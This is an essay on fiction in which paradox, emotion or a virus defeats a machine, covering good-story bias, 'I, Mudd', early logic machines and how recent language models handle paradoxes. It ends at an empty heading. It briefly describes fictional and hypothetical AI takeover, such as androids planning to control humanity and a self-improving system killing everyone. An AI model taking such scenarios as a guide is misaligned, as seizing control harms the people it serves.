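# Stories in which emotion, creativity or paradox defeats artificial intelligence

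## Three endings in which the machine loses, and the belief they may teach

Stories about artificial intelligence (AI) often set a powerful machine against the people who built it or live under it. In many of them the people win because the machine can't do something they can, for example love or shrug off a contradiction. This ending is common enough in films, television episodes and novels to count as a trope. Until recently most people had met capable machines only in fiction, so some of what they expect from real ones may come from these stories.

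The premise is common. *Position* (2024), a paper critical of inflated claims about AI, cites a study of the 134 highest-rated science fiction films on IMDB. Those films contained 108 robots with AI, of which 74 were humanoid, and 68 of those 74 were intelligent enough to deal with people on an almost human level. The paper also describes a typical plot: people look down on AI characters that are self-aware and want to survive, and the AI, superior in intellect and physical ability, comes to threaten humanity. The figures don't measure how often each kind of ending occurs.

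In a paradox ending, a contradiction or an unanswerable question disables the machine. (Fans call this a "logic bomb", which in computer security means hidden code that does damage when some condition is met.) The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Paradox* describes the device as routine to the point of cliché. Its example is Gordon R. Dickson's story "The Monkey Wrench" (1951), which draws on the saying of Epimenides the Cretan that all Cretans are liars. That saying is related to the liar paradox, the contradiction produced by a sentence such as "This sentence is false". According to the same entry, writers have also used paradoxes to bewilder dim-witted aliens, which suggests that the weakness belongs to any opponent the author wants to make literal-minded, not just to machines.

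In the emotion or creativity ending, people win through love, intuition or imagination, which the machine can neither produce nor anticipate. In Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965), a secret agent brings down the computer that rules a city by answering it with poetry. The last-minute virus is the most mechanical of the three endings. In *Independence Day* (1996), two men upload a computer virus to an alien mothership, and the shields of the whole invading fleet fail. Crews command that fleet, not an AI, but the victory follows the same pattern, in which a couple of people defeat a far more advanced opponent through a single weakness.

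### Why writers need a weakness

In this kind of story, the machine must be strong enough to threaten everyone, or little is at stake, yet a handful of heroes must beat it in the final minutes. They could not win if it were stronger in every way that mattered, so the writer gives it a single weakness that stays hidden until near the end.

John Cramer, a physicist who also writes science fiction, argued in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990) that good storytelling is at odds with accurate prophecy. He was writing about nanotechnology, but little of his argument depends on that. A story needs tension, which too powerful a technology spoils. It also needs a small cast, whereas real technological revolutions involve thousands of important players. And a character cannot be much more intelligent than the author. Cramer thought science fiction writers had an unimpressive record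 as prophets, and he knew of no story that had predicted AIDS or the end of the Iron Curtain.

The limit that most shapes these endings is the author's own intelligence. An author can say that a machine is a thousand times cleverer than any human being, but still has to invent its plans and the flaw in them. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that Hollywood's intelligent characters are people who have memorised a lot of science facts. It argues that a frightening villain would notice any blatant flaw in the plan that the audience can notice. The endings described above instead require a machine that has outthought everybody for most of the story to miss a flaw that is plain to viewers who have only just learned of it.

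Paradoxes, declarations of love and viruses work well as endings because one or two people can deliver them, they take effect at once, and the audience can follow them without training. A long programme of inspections might also stop a dangerous machine, but few people would want to watch a story about one.

A writer doesn't have to let the people win. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) the computer keeps control of the world, so the film needs no hidden flaw. The machine needs a weakness only if the story is to end happily. Writers who supply one haven't deceived anyone. As Gary Westfahl points out in *Pitfalls of Prophecy* (2009), science fiction writers repeatedly explain that they are exploring possible futures for entertainment or food for thought, without trying to predict the real one. Viewers who come away with a forecast have therefore made it themselves.

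### Good-story bias

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one account of how stories might teach such a belief. If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are plausible, he wrote, we should suspect ourselves of overestimating the scenarios that make good stories, because they feel familiar. He called this good-story bias. He asked when readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an event, he argued, may be much more probable than one in which human heroes fight off monsters or robot warriors, but it would be no fun to watch. His remedy is to give somewhat less credence to dramatic hypotheses and more to boring ones.

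Bostrom's example of an overrated scenario is a human victory. Good-story bias applies at least as well to the belief that somebody will stop killer robots as to the belief in killer robots, though readers tend to take it as a warning against the latter.

Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point more exact. Let H be the hypothesis that powerful machines will have a weakness which people can find in time, and let E be the observation that a film ends that way. Then

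odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H).

If studios would make the same film whether or not H is true, because audiences like it, the two probabilities on the right are equal and their ratio is 1. Watching one such film, or fifty, then leaves the odds unchanged. A viewer who starts at odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) and leaves at even odds has treated such endings as four times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Perhaps the true ratio is slightly above 1, since some writers consult engineers, but it is hard to see how it could be anywhere near 4.

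Bostrom had reasons to suspect good-story bias, but no measurement of its strength in practice. His argument opens with "suppose", and he called the data on how people estimate risks ambiguous. About three quarters of motorists think themselves safer than the typical driver. One study he cited found the data consistent with people estimating risks more or less rationally, although the public is widely thought to overrate heavily publicised dangers such as plane crashes. He added that even firm results about personal risks should be applied to the fate of humanity only with care.

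### Generalization from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky took up Bostrom's example five years later in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). The title names the error of treating invented events as if they were data about the world. He argued that correcting for fiction's particular distortions is not enough, because a story is the wrong kind of thing to use as a forecast. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and can say "I don't know", but a novelist has to pick one course of events and fill it with detail, down to the colour of a character's earrings. The reader then refers to all that detail by a short label, such as *The Matrix*, which makes it look like a single proposition that might be true or false.

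Yudkowsky described this problem in terms of bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. In his illustration, a scenario as specific as the one in *The Matrix* is one of 2^100 possibilities, so singling it out takes 100 bits. Someone with 98 bits would have narrowed the possibilities to four and would need only a little more evidence to choose among them. Nearly all the work is in getting that far, and a person who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped it. Someone who asks "Will love defeat the machine?" also skips it, by assuming a contest, a machine without love, and a moment when love makes the difference.

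People can draw on a film when they reason about AI without believing it. Yudkowsky noted that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Yet people respond to remarks about very smart AI by asking whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. In his words, "The movie is not believed, but it is available." He caught himself making the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain-computer interfaces would add little to intelligence, Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

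Endings in which the machine loses could raise a viewer's estimate of the chance that people could stop a powerful machine that had turned on them. She has no historical case to consult, so she thinks of films. In most of the ones she remembers, people won late in the story by finding out what the machine lacked. Psychologists use the term availability heuristic for the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. If she relies on it, her estimate rises, even though she knows the films are fiction. She may also ask what the machine's weakness will be without first asking whether it will have one that anybody can reach.

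That mechanism is plausible, but Yudkowsky offered little else to support it. His evidence about films is what people say when he brings up advanced AI and what journalists ask him. Experiments on what people learn from fiction are a better test.

*Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, an essay in the newsletter Understanding AI, raises an objection that limits both arguments. The scenario in which one system improves its own design, becomes superintelligent and kills everybody, it argues, has the small cast and simple plot of a film, whereas real history is messier. The objection is fair. Good-story bias is a reason to discount vivid human victories and vivid machine victories alike, and citing it only against the first is selective. Accounting for the bias removes one bad reason for confidence but doesn't show who would win, and any remaining reasons have to come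 from facts about machines.

### The two parts of a human-advantage belief

These endings might lead viewers to believe that people have a mental ability that capable machines lack, and that this ability would decide a contest between them. This human-advantage belief combines two claims, that the machine lacks the ability and that it loses because of this. Films present the two claims together, since the scene that reveals the lack is usually also the one in which the machine is defeated.

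A human-advantage belief is true only if the machine lacks some quality X and that lack puts it at a disadvantage. Either claim can be true without the other. In an argument about free will, a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten noted that the chess program Stockfish has none and can still beat Magnus Carlsen. Conversely, a chess program that could not recognize when to give up a piece for a later attack would lose games because of it, but strong programs give up pieces all the time.

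They must also be true of X in the same sense. Saying that a machine "does not understand love" may mean that it feels no love, or that it cannot predict what people in love will do. It is easier to believe that a computer feels no love, but the inability to predict people in love is what would make it lose a fight.

The virus ending fits the definition less well, because the enemy lacks ordinary computer security rather than a mental ability. The human advantage is general resourcefulness. The belief that somebody clever will find the security flaw in time is still a belief about who wins and why, so the same tests apply.

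Four questions follow, and they are worth putting to every such story.

1. What must the machine lack for the ending to work?
2. Did machines of the time lack it?
3. Do the systems of 2026 lack it?
4. Would lacking it cost the machine the contest?

The first question is harder to answer than it looks, because characters may talk about a soul or a heart when the machine loses for a more mundane reason, such as a missing check on incoming data. The second and third test the claim about what machines lack, first against the computers of the story's time and then against today's. This is fairer to the writers, since a scriptwriter of the 1960s could be right about the computers of the 1960s and wrong about ours. Answers to the third soon go out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), leading systems pass professional licensing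 exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do three years earlier, when ChatGPT launched. A film never has to argue for its answer to the fourth question, because the audience watches the machine lose.

The AI systems of 2026 that matter most here are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and used in chatbots. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes them as neural networks that learn from books, web pages and source code to predict how a sequence continues, and that generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A model that did not write out its working answered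 "a sugar cube" and reinterpreted each clue to fit. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. Training had adjusted the strengths of the connections inside each network until its predictions improved, and programmers did not write the rules by which either model reached its answer. Both are therefore very different from the computer of older fiction that follows its instructions exactly.

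## "I, Mudd" and the robot stopped by the liar paradox

"I, Mudd", a *Star Trek* episode that aired on 3 November 1967, has probably the most familiar paradox ending on television. An android named Norman hijacks the starship *Enterprise* and flies it to a planet where 200,000 androids serve a stranded swindler, Harry Mudd. The androids take the ship, leave its crew on the planet, and explain that they will serve the human race until it depends on them and they can control it. The crew have no hope of winning a fight because the androids are stronger and faster.

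Captain Kirk comes across the androids' weakness while arguing for his ship. He tells one of the hundreds of identical female androids named Alice that the *Enterprise* is a beautiful lady and the crew love her. Alice stalls, repeats the word "illogical" and calls on Norman to co-ordinate. Spock, the science officer, infers that Norman is the central mind for all the androids, and the crew prepare a performance.

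The crew begin with the Alices. Two officers mime a flute and a fiddle while two others dance, and Spock tells one Alice that he loves her and another that he hates her, because the two are identical. The Alices shut down. In front of Norman, the crew then pretend to shoot the chief engineer with their fingers and set off an imaginary bomb. Reactor's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010) gives the dialogue that disables Norman. He objects that there was no explosion, and Mudd says that he lied. Kirk agrees and adds, "Everything Harry tells you is a lie." Mudd then says, "I am lying." Norman tries to reason this through aloud, asks for an explanation, and stops working as smoke comes out of his head.

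DeCandido (2016), in *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch*, preferred this victory to Kirk's others over computers because humour is so subjective and ridiculous that it might really make a machine fail. He may be right that clowning would confuse a machine, but a program that cannot classify its input usually reports an error or guesses badly, and rarely shuts down. The liar paradox is more likely to stop a machine, because it defeats careful as well as clumsy reasoning.

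### Kirk's statement and Mudd's

Norman hears two statements. If "lie" simply means "false statement", which is how he takes it, they are:

K (Kirk): Everything Harry says is false.

M (Mudd): What I am now saying is false.

Kirk's claim that everything Harry says is a lie is false rather than paradoxical, because Harry had told the truth seconds earlier. When Norman pointed out that there had been no explosion, Harry truthfully admitted that he had lied, and Kirk confirmed it. Epimenides' saying that Cretans always lie is likewise false, and not a paradox, if any Cretan has ever said something true.

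M is the liar sentence, which says of itself that it is false. If M is true, then it is false, because that is what it says. If M is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Assuming that every sentence is either true or false, and never both, therefore leads to a contradiction.

Norman's reasoning depends on Kirk's claim that everything Mudd says is a lie. Norman argues that if the claim is true, then "I am lying" is a lie, so Mudd is telling the truth, which he can't be doing because everything he says is a lie. A logician would conclude from this contradiction that Kirk's claim is false, particularly since it came from an enemy who had just been miming a bomb. Mudd's "I am lying" would still be a paradox without it. Kirk's line is more useful to the audience, who might otherwise miss the trap.

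Two speakers can create a liar paradox together, but their statements have to be related differently than in "I, Mudd". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives the example of a brother and sister, Max and Agnes. Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. Either remark would be unproblematic if the other person had made an ordinary claim, such as one about the weather. Together they produce a contradiction, although neither refers to itself.

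Calling M neither true nor false doesn't settle the matter, as the encyclopedia explains, because the paradox arises again with the sentence "This sentence is not true". If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true. That is what it states, so it is true after all. Logicians have proposed many repairs, some to the rules for the word "true" and some to logic itself, and they still disagree about which is right.

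Kirk can't solve the paradox either. He and Mudd are unharmed because they don't have to finish the problem. In this scene, Norman lacks the ability to leave a question unanswered, which is much more modest than imagination or a soul.

### Other machines that could not cope

Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941) often appears in lists of paradox endings, but its robot breaks down because it cannot obey its first rule, which is that it may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The robot can read minds and sees that the truth would hurt people's feelings, so it tells them what they want to hear. Eventually it faces a question to which the truth, a lie and silence would all cause pain, and it collapses.

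Asimov's robot has one rule and three possible actions, all of which break the rule, but no sentence in the story is both true and false. Programmers often meet this situation. A program that has to fit forty classes into thirty rooms at the same hour cannot find a timetable that follows its rules. It will either report that or, if the designer has ranked the rules, break the least important one. Asimov's robot needed a rule for choosing the least harmful action.

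Gordon Dickson's "The Monkey Wrench" (1951) is much closer to "I, Mudd". A visitor to a weather station on Venus bets that he can put its computer out of action, and tells it to reject what he is saying because everything he says is incorrect. He wins the bet, but the computer devotes its whole capacity to the problem and stops running the station that keeps him and his host alive. Damon Knight's anthology *The Metal Smile* reprinted the story in 1968, as Schlock Value's *Monkey Wrench* (2019) records, soon after "I, Mudd" aired.

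Kirk had already talked other machines to death. *What Does God Need with a Computer?*, an article on the official *Star Trek* site, groups these scenes together as one tactic, that of presenting a computer with a "fallacious paradox". The description fits Norman better than the rest. In "The Changeling" (1967) a space probe called Nomad destroys whatever is imperfect, and Kirk shows it that it has made a mistake itself. The argument runs:

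1. Nomad must destroy anything that makes errors.
2. Nomad has made an error.
3. Therefore Nomad must destroy Nomad.

Nomad reasons validly from a badly drafted instruction and carries it out correctly. Kirk uses much the same method on two other computers. He persuades Landru, which rules a planet, that it does more harm than good, and he later makes the M-5 see that it has gone too far. Such endings require a machine that accepts an argument against its own existence and acts on it at once, but the machine need not break down when it meets a contradiction.

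The British series *The Prisoner* used a similar plot in "The General" (1967), in which the hero destroys a supercomputer by asking it "Why?". The question has too little content to have an answer, but it is not a contradiction, and a real computer of the period would have treated it as a typing error. The robot in the 1960s series *Lost in Space* behaved more like a real computer. It announced that an order "does not compute" and refused to continue until somebody gave it a better one.

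Within six years of "I, Mudd", television writers could count on viewers to expect the trick. In the *Doctor Who* story "The Green Death" (1973), the Doctor tries the liar paradox on a computer called BOSS, which pretends to struggle with it while summoning the guards. In the cartoon *Futurama*, a robot Santa Claus survives a paradox thanks to his "paradox-absorbing crumple zones". In the video game *Portal 2* (2011), a computer recites "This sentence is false" to a rival while telling herself not to think about it, but the rival is too dim-witted to be harmed, so he answers "true" and carries on.

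Such jokes work only on people who know the device and find it a little silly. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction similarly specifies that the victims in these stories are "insufficiently resilient" computers. But the parodies don't show how many viewers in 1967 thought Norman's breakdown was a fair picture of a computer, and a person can laugh at the smoke and still think a contradiction would do a logical machine some harm.

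### The relay machine that switched back and forth

Something like it happened once, twenty years before the episode. *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (Berkeley, 1949) describes a machine that two Harvard undergraduates, Theodore Kalin and William Burkhart, built between March and June 1947. They were taking a logic course and had grown tired of working out truth tables. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the statements in an argument and shows whether the whole comes out true for each. Two statements need four lines, and twelve, the most the machine could handle, need 2^12 = 4,096.

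The parts, many of them war surplus, cost about $150 and fitted into a metal box 30 inches long. The operator set dials to enter the statements and the words that joined them, such as "and" or "if... then". The machine then went through the table at roughly half a second a line, and a yellow lamp lit up whenever the combined statement was true. A full table took 38 minutes. For some months the machine was in the office of a life insurance company, where people studied whether it could help draft contracts and rules. One purpose of such checking is to find clauses that contradict each other.

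Kalin and Burkhart's machine could handle an ordinary contradiction. Berkeley showed how to do logic by arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If a statement P has the value p, then "not P" has the value 1 − p, and "P and not P" has the value p × (1 − p), which is 0 whether p is 1 or 0. The machine's yellow lamp would therefore have stayed dark on every line.

According to Gardner's *Logic Machines and Diagrams* (1958), some paradoxes instead made the machine switch rapidly between true and false. Kalin described one example in a 1947 letter to Burkhart. He thought it might be a version of Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and added, "Anyway, it makes a hell of a racket." *Logic Machines*, a later history of these devices, also mentions the lights alternating between true and false. It gives "this statement is false" as an example of a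 logical paradox, though Kalin may have tried a different one.

A relay explains both the switching and the noise. It is a switch that an electromagnet pulls open or closed, and the machine had 85 of them. Suppose that the wiring leads a relay's output back to its own input in reverse, so that the relay turns off whenever it is on and turns on whenever it is off. It then follows the rule

next value = NOT present value.

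Starting from 0, the values alternate between 0 and 1 for as long as the power lasts. An electric bell works the same way. Its magnet pulls the hammer, the movement breaks the magnet's own circuit, the hammer springs back, and the circuit closes again.

The liar sentence has the same form. Its value p must equal the value of its denial, 1 − p, so p can only be one half. A relay has no halfway position, so it keeps switching between true and false, and a lamp connected to it blinks. The logical contradiction, that the sentence is true if and only if it is false, does not arise in the relay because it takes a moment to move and is never in both states at once.

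Gardner did not print the setting that Kalin used, but Berkeley's list of controls suggests how an operator could have made such a loop. Each joining word had dials that selected its inputs, and an input could be the output of another joining word. Two of them could therefore feed each other, with a denial switch on one to reverse the signal. This circuit would have the same structure as the Max and Agnes example.

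There is no record that the episode did the machine lasting damage. Berkeley reported that it had been out of order for less than 2 per cent of its operating time, and Burkhart still owned it when Gardner wrote about it eleven years later. Changing a setting or switching off the power was enough to stop the noise.

Other logic machines had no such loop. Gardner explains a method for digital computers in which each statement becomes a row of digits, one for each line of the truth table. If A is 0101, then "not A" is 1010. To join two statements with "and", the computer multiplies the digits in each position, so "A and not A" gives 0000. A row of zeros means that no situation makes all the premises true. A contradiction is therefore an ordinary result, and often the one the user was looking for.

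### What a contradiction does to other programs

In most software, a contradiction is just two pieces of stored data, and they don't have to agree unless somebody has written a rule that requires it. A company's database may hold two dates of birth for the same customer, and it will print whichever one a clerk's query reaches.

Programs that draw conclusions by classical logic are more exposed, because in that logic a contradiction implies every statement whatever. Logicians call this explosion. The derivation takes four lines, with P and Q standing for any two statements:

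1. P. (Premise)
2. Not P. (Premise)
3. P or Q. (From 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is true)
4. Q. (From 2 and 3, because one of the two must hold and line 2 rules out P)

A system that has stored both "the airlock is shut" and "the airlock is not shut" can prove that Kirk is an android and, by the same reasoning, that he isn't. It keeps running, but it is useless as a guide because it can prove anything it is asked to prove. This may be more dangerous than a breakdown with visible smoke, because it can go unnoticed.

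Paraconsistent logics are designed to stop a contradiction from spreading in this way. Many of them block line 4. Suppose that P is both true and false, as a contradictory statement might be, and that Q is only false. Then lines 1 and 2 are true, and line 3 is true because P is. Line 4 is false, so the last step leads from truths to a falsehood, and these logics don't accept it as a general rule. This also limits everyday reasoning. A man who knows that his keys are in his coat or his bag, and that they aren't in his coat, can no longer conclude by logic alone that they are in his bag. He also has to assume that the facts about his coat are consistent.

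The encyclopedia's article contains a variant of the liar paradox that would have been more useful to Kirk than the original: "Either this sentence is not true or 1 = 0". If the sentence is not true, then its first half is correct, which makes the whole sentence true. So the sentence must be true, which makes its first half false. Its second half must therefore be true, and 1 equals 0. Any other claim could replace "1 = 0", so Kirk could have used "Norman must return the *Enterprise*" and proved it to a machine that accepted this reasoning about truth.

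### Endless loops and how to stop them

Even if a contradiction doesn't stop a program, an endless task might. This seems to be what happens to Norman, who goes back and forth between "you lie" and "you tell the truth". A program told to keep replacing x with NOT x until x stops changing would also alternate between two values and never finish.

It would be convenient to have a checker that examined any program in advance and said whether it would ever stop. The mathematician Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such checker can exist, a result now known as the undecidability of the halting problem. The proof uses a trick very like Mudd's:

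1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether that program will halt on that input.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives a program as input, it asks H whether that program halts when given its own text. If H answers "it halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D halts, D loops. If H answers that D runs forever, D halts.

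H is wrong in both cases, so there was no such H. (Gödel's theorem, a slightly earlier result about what formal systems can prove, also depends on a relative of the liar sentence.)

This limit applies to a method that must work for every program. Many loops are easy to detect. A program that takes no new input and makes no random choices will repeat forever if it returns to exactly the same internal state. The loop of NOTs returns to its starting state after two steps, so Norman would have needed only to notice the repetition to escape.

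A step limit is cruder but covers every case. The computer counts the operations a task has used and stops the task when the count reaches a fixed number, such as a million. This works without determining whether the task would have ended. Because there is no perfect checker, the limit will sometimes stop a calculation that needed one more step, but no task can run for longer than the limit allows. The counter has to sit outside the task so that the task can't switch it off.

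A spreadsheet user can create a numerical version of the liar sentence by entering the formula "1 minus the value of this cell" in a cell. Microsoft Excel normally warns of a circular reference. If the user turns on repeated calculation, Excel calculates the formula 100 times by default, alternating between 0 and 1, then stops and shows the last result.

### What Norman had to lack, and what computers lacked in 1967

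The ending requires several weaknesses together, not just a lack of humour. Norman must treat every sentence as true or false and accept statements from people who are plainly trying to trick him. He must also be unable to abandon a problem or limit the effort he spends on it. That effort must then damage his hardware, and his failure must disable the other androids.

The last requirement doesn't hold up even within the episode. DeCandido objects that Spock has no reason to think androids must have a central computer, since other androids in the series work without one. Norman had also switched himself off on the bridge of the *Enterprise* during the four-day voyage, while the androids at home apparently kept serving Mudd.

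A few real special-purpose machines had part of this weakness. In a relay machine whose output fed back into its input, a self-denying statement could, at certain settings, start a cycle that the machine could not end. By 1960 this kind of work was moving to general-purpose computers. *Logic Machines* describes how Hao Wang programmed an IBM 704 to test 220 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, in under three minutes. Such a program carries out its instructions in order and loops only if they send it back to an earlier step.

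Programs in the 1960s looped fairly often, usually because of a programmer's mistake, so computer centres set time limits on jobs. Typing Mudd's sentence into one of those computers would most likely have produced an error message, because they had no program for judging whether English sentences were true. A badly written program for doing so would have run until it reached the time limit or an operator cancelled it.

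## What today's language models do with paradoxes

In July 2026 a blogger tried something close to Kirk's trick on fourteen language models, using a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. An Anthropic researcher had just published the counterexample after finding it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points can land on the same spot. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0).

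Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can check this. But the models' training data predated the discovery and described the conjecture as an open problem more than 80 years old, so a correct calculation would contradict that data. A forum user had reported that a coding assistant, given the formula, verified it in seven different ways. The blogger remarked that the old science-fiction trope in which a logic bomb drives robots mad and they repeat "does not compute" might be real after all.

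Seven of the fourteen models confirmed the counterexample, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five rejected it, arguing wrongly that the determinant varies from place to place. Claude Opus 4.8 treated the counterexample as already known and asked for more information, and MiniMax M3 reached its length limit before answering. None of them could search the web. The blogger asked again, this time claiming that a cat had produced the formula by jumping on the keyboard. The conclusions were much the same, with some jokes about the cat. Grok 4.5 repeated itself for a while in its working, and MiniMax M3 answered but did not address the conjecture. The blogger had expected a breakdown and decided the models had coped rather gracefully.

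Five wrong answers out of fourteen is a poor score on a question that algebra software can settle, but a wrong answer is not a breakdown. The counterexample is also not a paradox, because it contradicts an old belief rather than itself, and a reasoner can resolve the conflict by dropping that belief. The liar sentence contradicts itself, so it can't be resolved this way.

### Why the liar sentence does not stop a language model

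Norman stops because he has to decide whether Mudd is lying before he can do anything else. A language model doesn't have to determine whether a sentence is true or false before it continues. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that the model only has to predict the next token. Each prediction is a fixed series of calculations. In Llama-3.3-70B, for example, the numbers that represent the text pass once through each of 80 layers, whatever the text is about.

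Given a paradox, a language model produces text about it. Philosophers have written about the liar paradox for more than two thousand years, and much of that writing, or writing about it, is on the web. A likely continuation of "This sentence is false" is therefore an explanation of why the sentence is paradoxical.

A language model can still get into a loop, because every token it produces becomes part of its next input. Kalin and Burkhart's relay machine also fed its output back in. A language model stops when it produces a special token that marks the end of the text, or when the software running it reaches a limit on the length of the output. The length limit is a step limit, and nothing in the text can override it.

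In 2025 people discovered an example of this feedback. When they asked ChatGPT for the seahorse emoji, it produced a string of wrong ones, apologised and tried again. There has never been a seahorse emoji. Somebody proposed one, but the proposal failed in 2018. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes two guesses by Theia Vogel, who investigated the episode, about why models behave as if there were one. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, and the training data may include text they wrote. Models may also infer that it exists because there are emoji for so many other sea creatures.

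An explanation by Brian Huang, which Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes, describes what happens inside:

1. The model builds an internal list of numbers that combines "seahorse" with "emoji".
2. The output stage compares that list with every token in the vocabulary and picks the closest match.
3. No token for a seahorse emoji exists, so the closest match is something else, such as a fish.

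The text now has a fish where it should have a seahorse. The model is therefore likely to continue with a correction and another attempt, which fails for the same reason. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 stringing together emoji of horses, unicorns and water animals. Claude did little better, while Gemini and Meta AI replied that the emoji doesn't exist. Despite the headline, ChatGPT didn't turn off. According to heise, it eventually gave the right answer and suggested combining other emoji instead.

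This was probably the most public case of a chatbot floundering over a short, harmless question. A false belief combined with a gap in the vocabulary caused the failure, which had nothing to do with logic.

### Missing contradictions and imagining them

A model that keeps talking may still talk nonsense about a paradox. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaSuite*, measured how well models recognise contradictions. They started from 60 well-known paradoxes, had GPT-4o write thousands of new ones, and filtered these with human reviewers until 1,917 remained, of which 917 formed the test. A model had to judge whether the statement led to a contradiction, and then derive one both from the assumption that it was true and from the assumption that it was false. The score was

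0.5 × J + 0.25 × P1 + 0.25 × P2,

where J is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, and P1 and P2 grade the two proofs from 0 to 1. A separate score covered the model's explanation of where the paradox came from. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 77 out of 100 for contradictions and 67 for explanations. Llama-3.1-8B came last with 55 and 27. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier.

Some of the marking is debatable. One item asks whether an omnipotent being can create a task that it cannot complete. A model replied that there was no contradiction, since omnipotence covers only what is logically possible. Many theologians would agree. The reply scored 25 out of 100 for contradictions but got full marks for explanation, based on the same idea. Flaws in the marking probably don't fully explain the weaker models' low scores, though, because training raised them. When Chen and colleagues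 trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 1,000 paradoxes, its scores rose from 60 and 43 to 80 and 69, slightly above o1's.

A test made up of paradoxes has another drawback. A model that answered "contradiction" every time would collect half the marks without any reasoning. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, looked for exactly that habit, using statements that go round in a circle but are perfectly consistent. The simplest example has three speakers:

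- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

Someone who tries to settle A has to look at B, then C, then A again, and never finishes. It works better to assume an answer and check it. If C were true, B would also be true, because C says so. But B says that C is false, so C cannot be true. Since C is false, B is true, and therefore A is too. C's claim that A is false is then wrong, which is consistent with C being false. The only solution is therefore that A and B are true and C is false. The liar sentence has no solution, and "This sentence is true" has two.

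Bae built 56 puzzles like this, each with four to six statements and exactly one solution, and asked models whether a particular statement was true, false, undetermined or part of an inconsistent set. Every puzzle was solvable, so "inconsistent" was always wrong. Each puzzle had a twin in which constants replaced the references that made it circular. In a twin of the three-speaker example, C would say "FALSE and TRUE", the values of its two claims about A and B in the solution. C is then false, the values of B and A follow directly, and the solution is the same.

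The tests took place in October 2026, but the four open models were from 2024 and 2025. They had between 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and three of them were small by current standards. Each model gave 112 answers to the circular puzzles and 112 to the twins.

| Model | "Inconsistent" (circular) | "Inconsistent" (twin) | Correct (circular) | Correct (twin) |
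|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 17% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 16% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 64% | 98% |

On average, the circle raised the rate of wrong "inconsistent" verdicts by 31 percentage points. The rise for Llama-3.2-11B could be due to chance, since that model also called many of the twins inconsistent.

Difficulty alone does not explain the effect. Bae also rewrote each puzzle as a list of conditions on bits named by letters, such as "bit A equals 0", with no mention of truth. The models got 18% of these right, against 32% of the circular versions, but answered "inconsistent" 36 percentage points less often. Unfamiliar wording does not explain the effect either. When Bae compared circular puzzles with non-circular ones whose text was about equally predictable to each model, the gap was still 37 points.

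The networks' internal activity suggests what goes wrong. Bae used simple sums to find the pattern of activity that separates true statements from false ones, then looked for that pattern at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. It indicated the right answer fairly often for the twins but no better than chance for the circular puzzles. It was also near chance for the lists of conditions, but the models seldom called those "inconsistent", so an unsettled value isn't enough by itself to produce that verdict. Bae interprets this to mean that when models can't settle a claim about truth step by step, they take it as a sign of contradiction. That rule gives the right answer for the liar but the wrong one for the three speakers.

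The models' answers also depended on whether a puzzle had a solution. On 36 circular puzzles with no solution, they answered "inconsistent" 64% of the time, compared with 45% on the puzzles with one solution. Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate of the four models, correctly labelled every liar sentence in a separate set. Individual answers were unstable. When Bae reran 256 questions one at a time, only 175 verdicts stayed the same, although the gap between circular puzzles and their twins remained.

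Bae limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, and 4% of answers reached that limit. Most of these came from Qwen3-VL-8B, which reasons at length and was the best of the four models at these puzzles. The other 96% of answers ended on their own, though the puzzles can keep a careless reasoner going in circles indefinitely.

### Questions that have no answer

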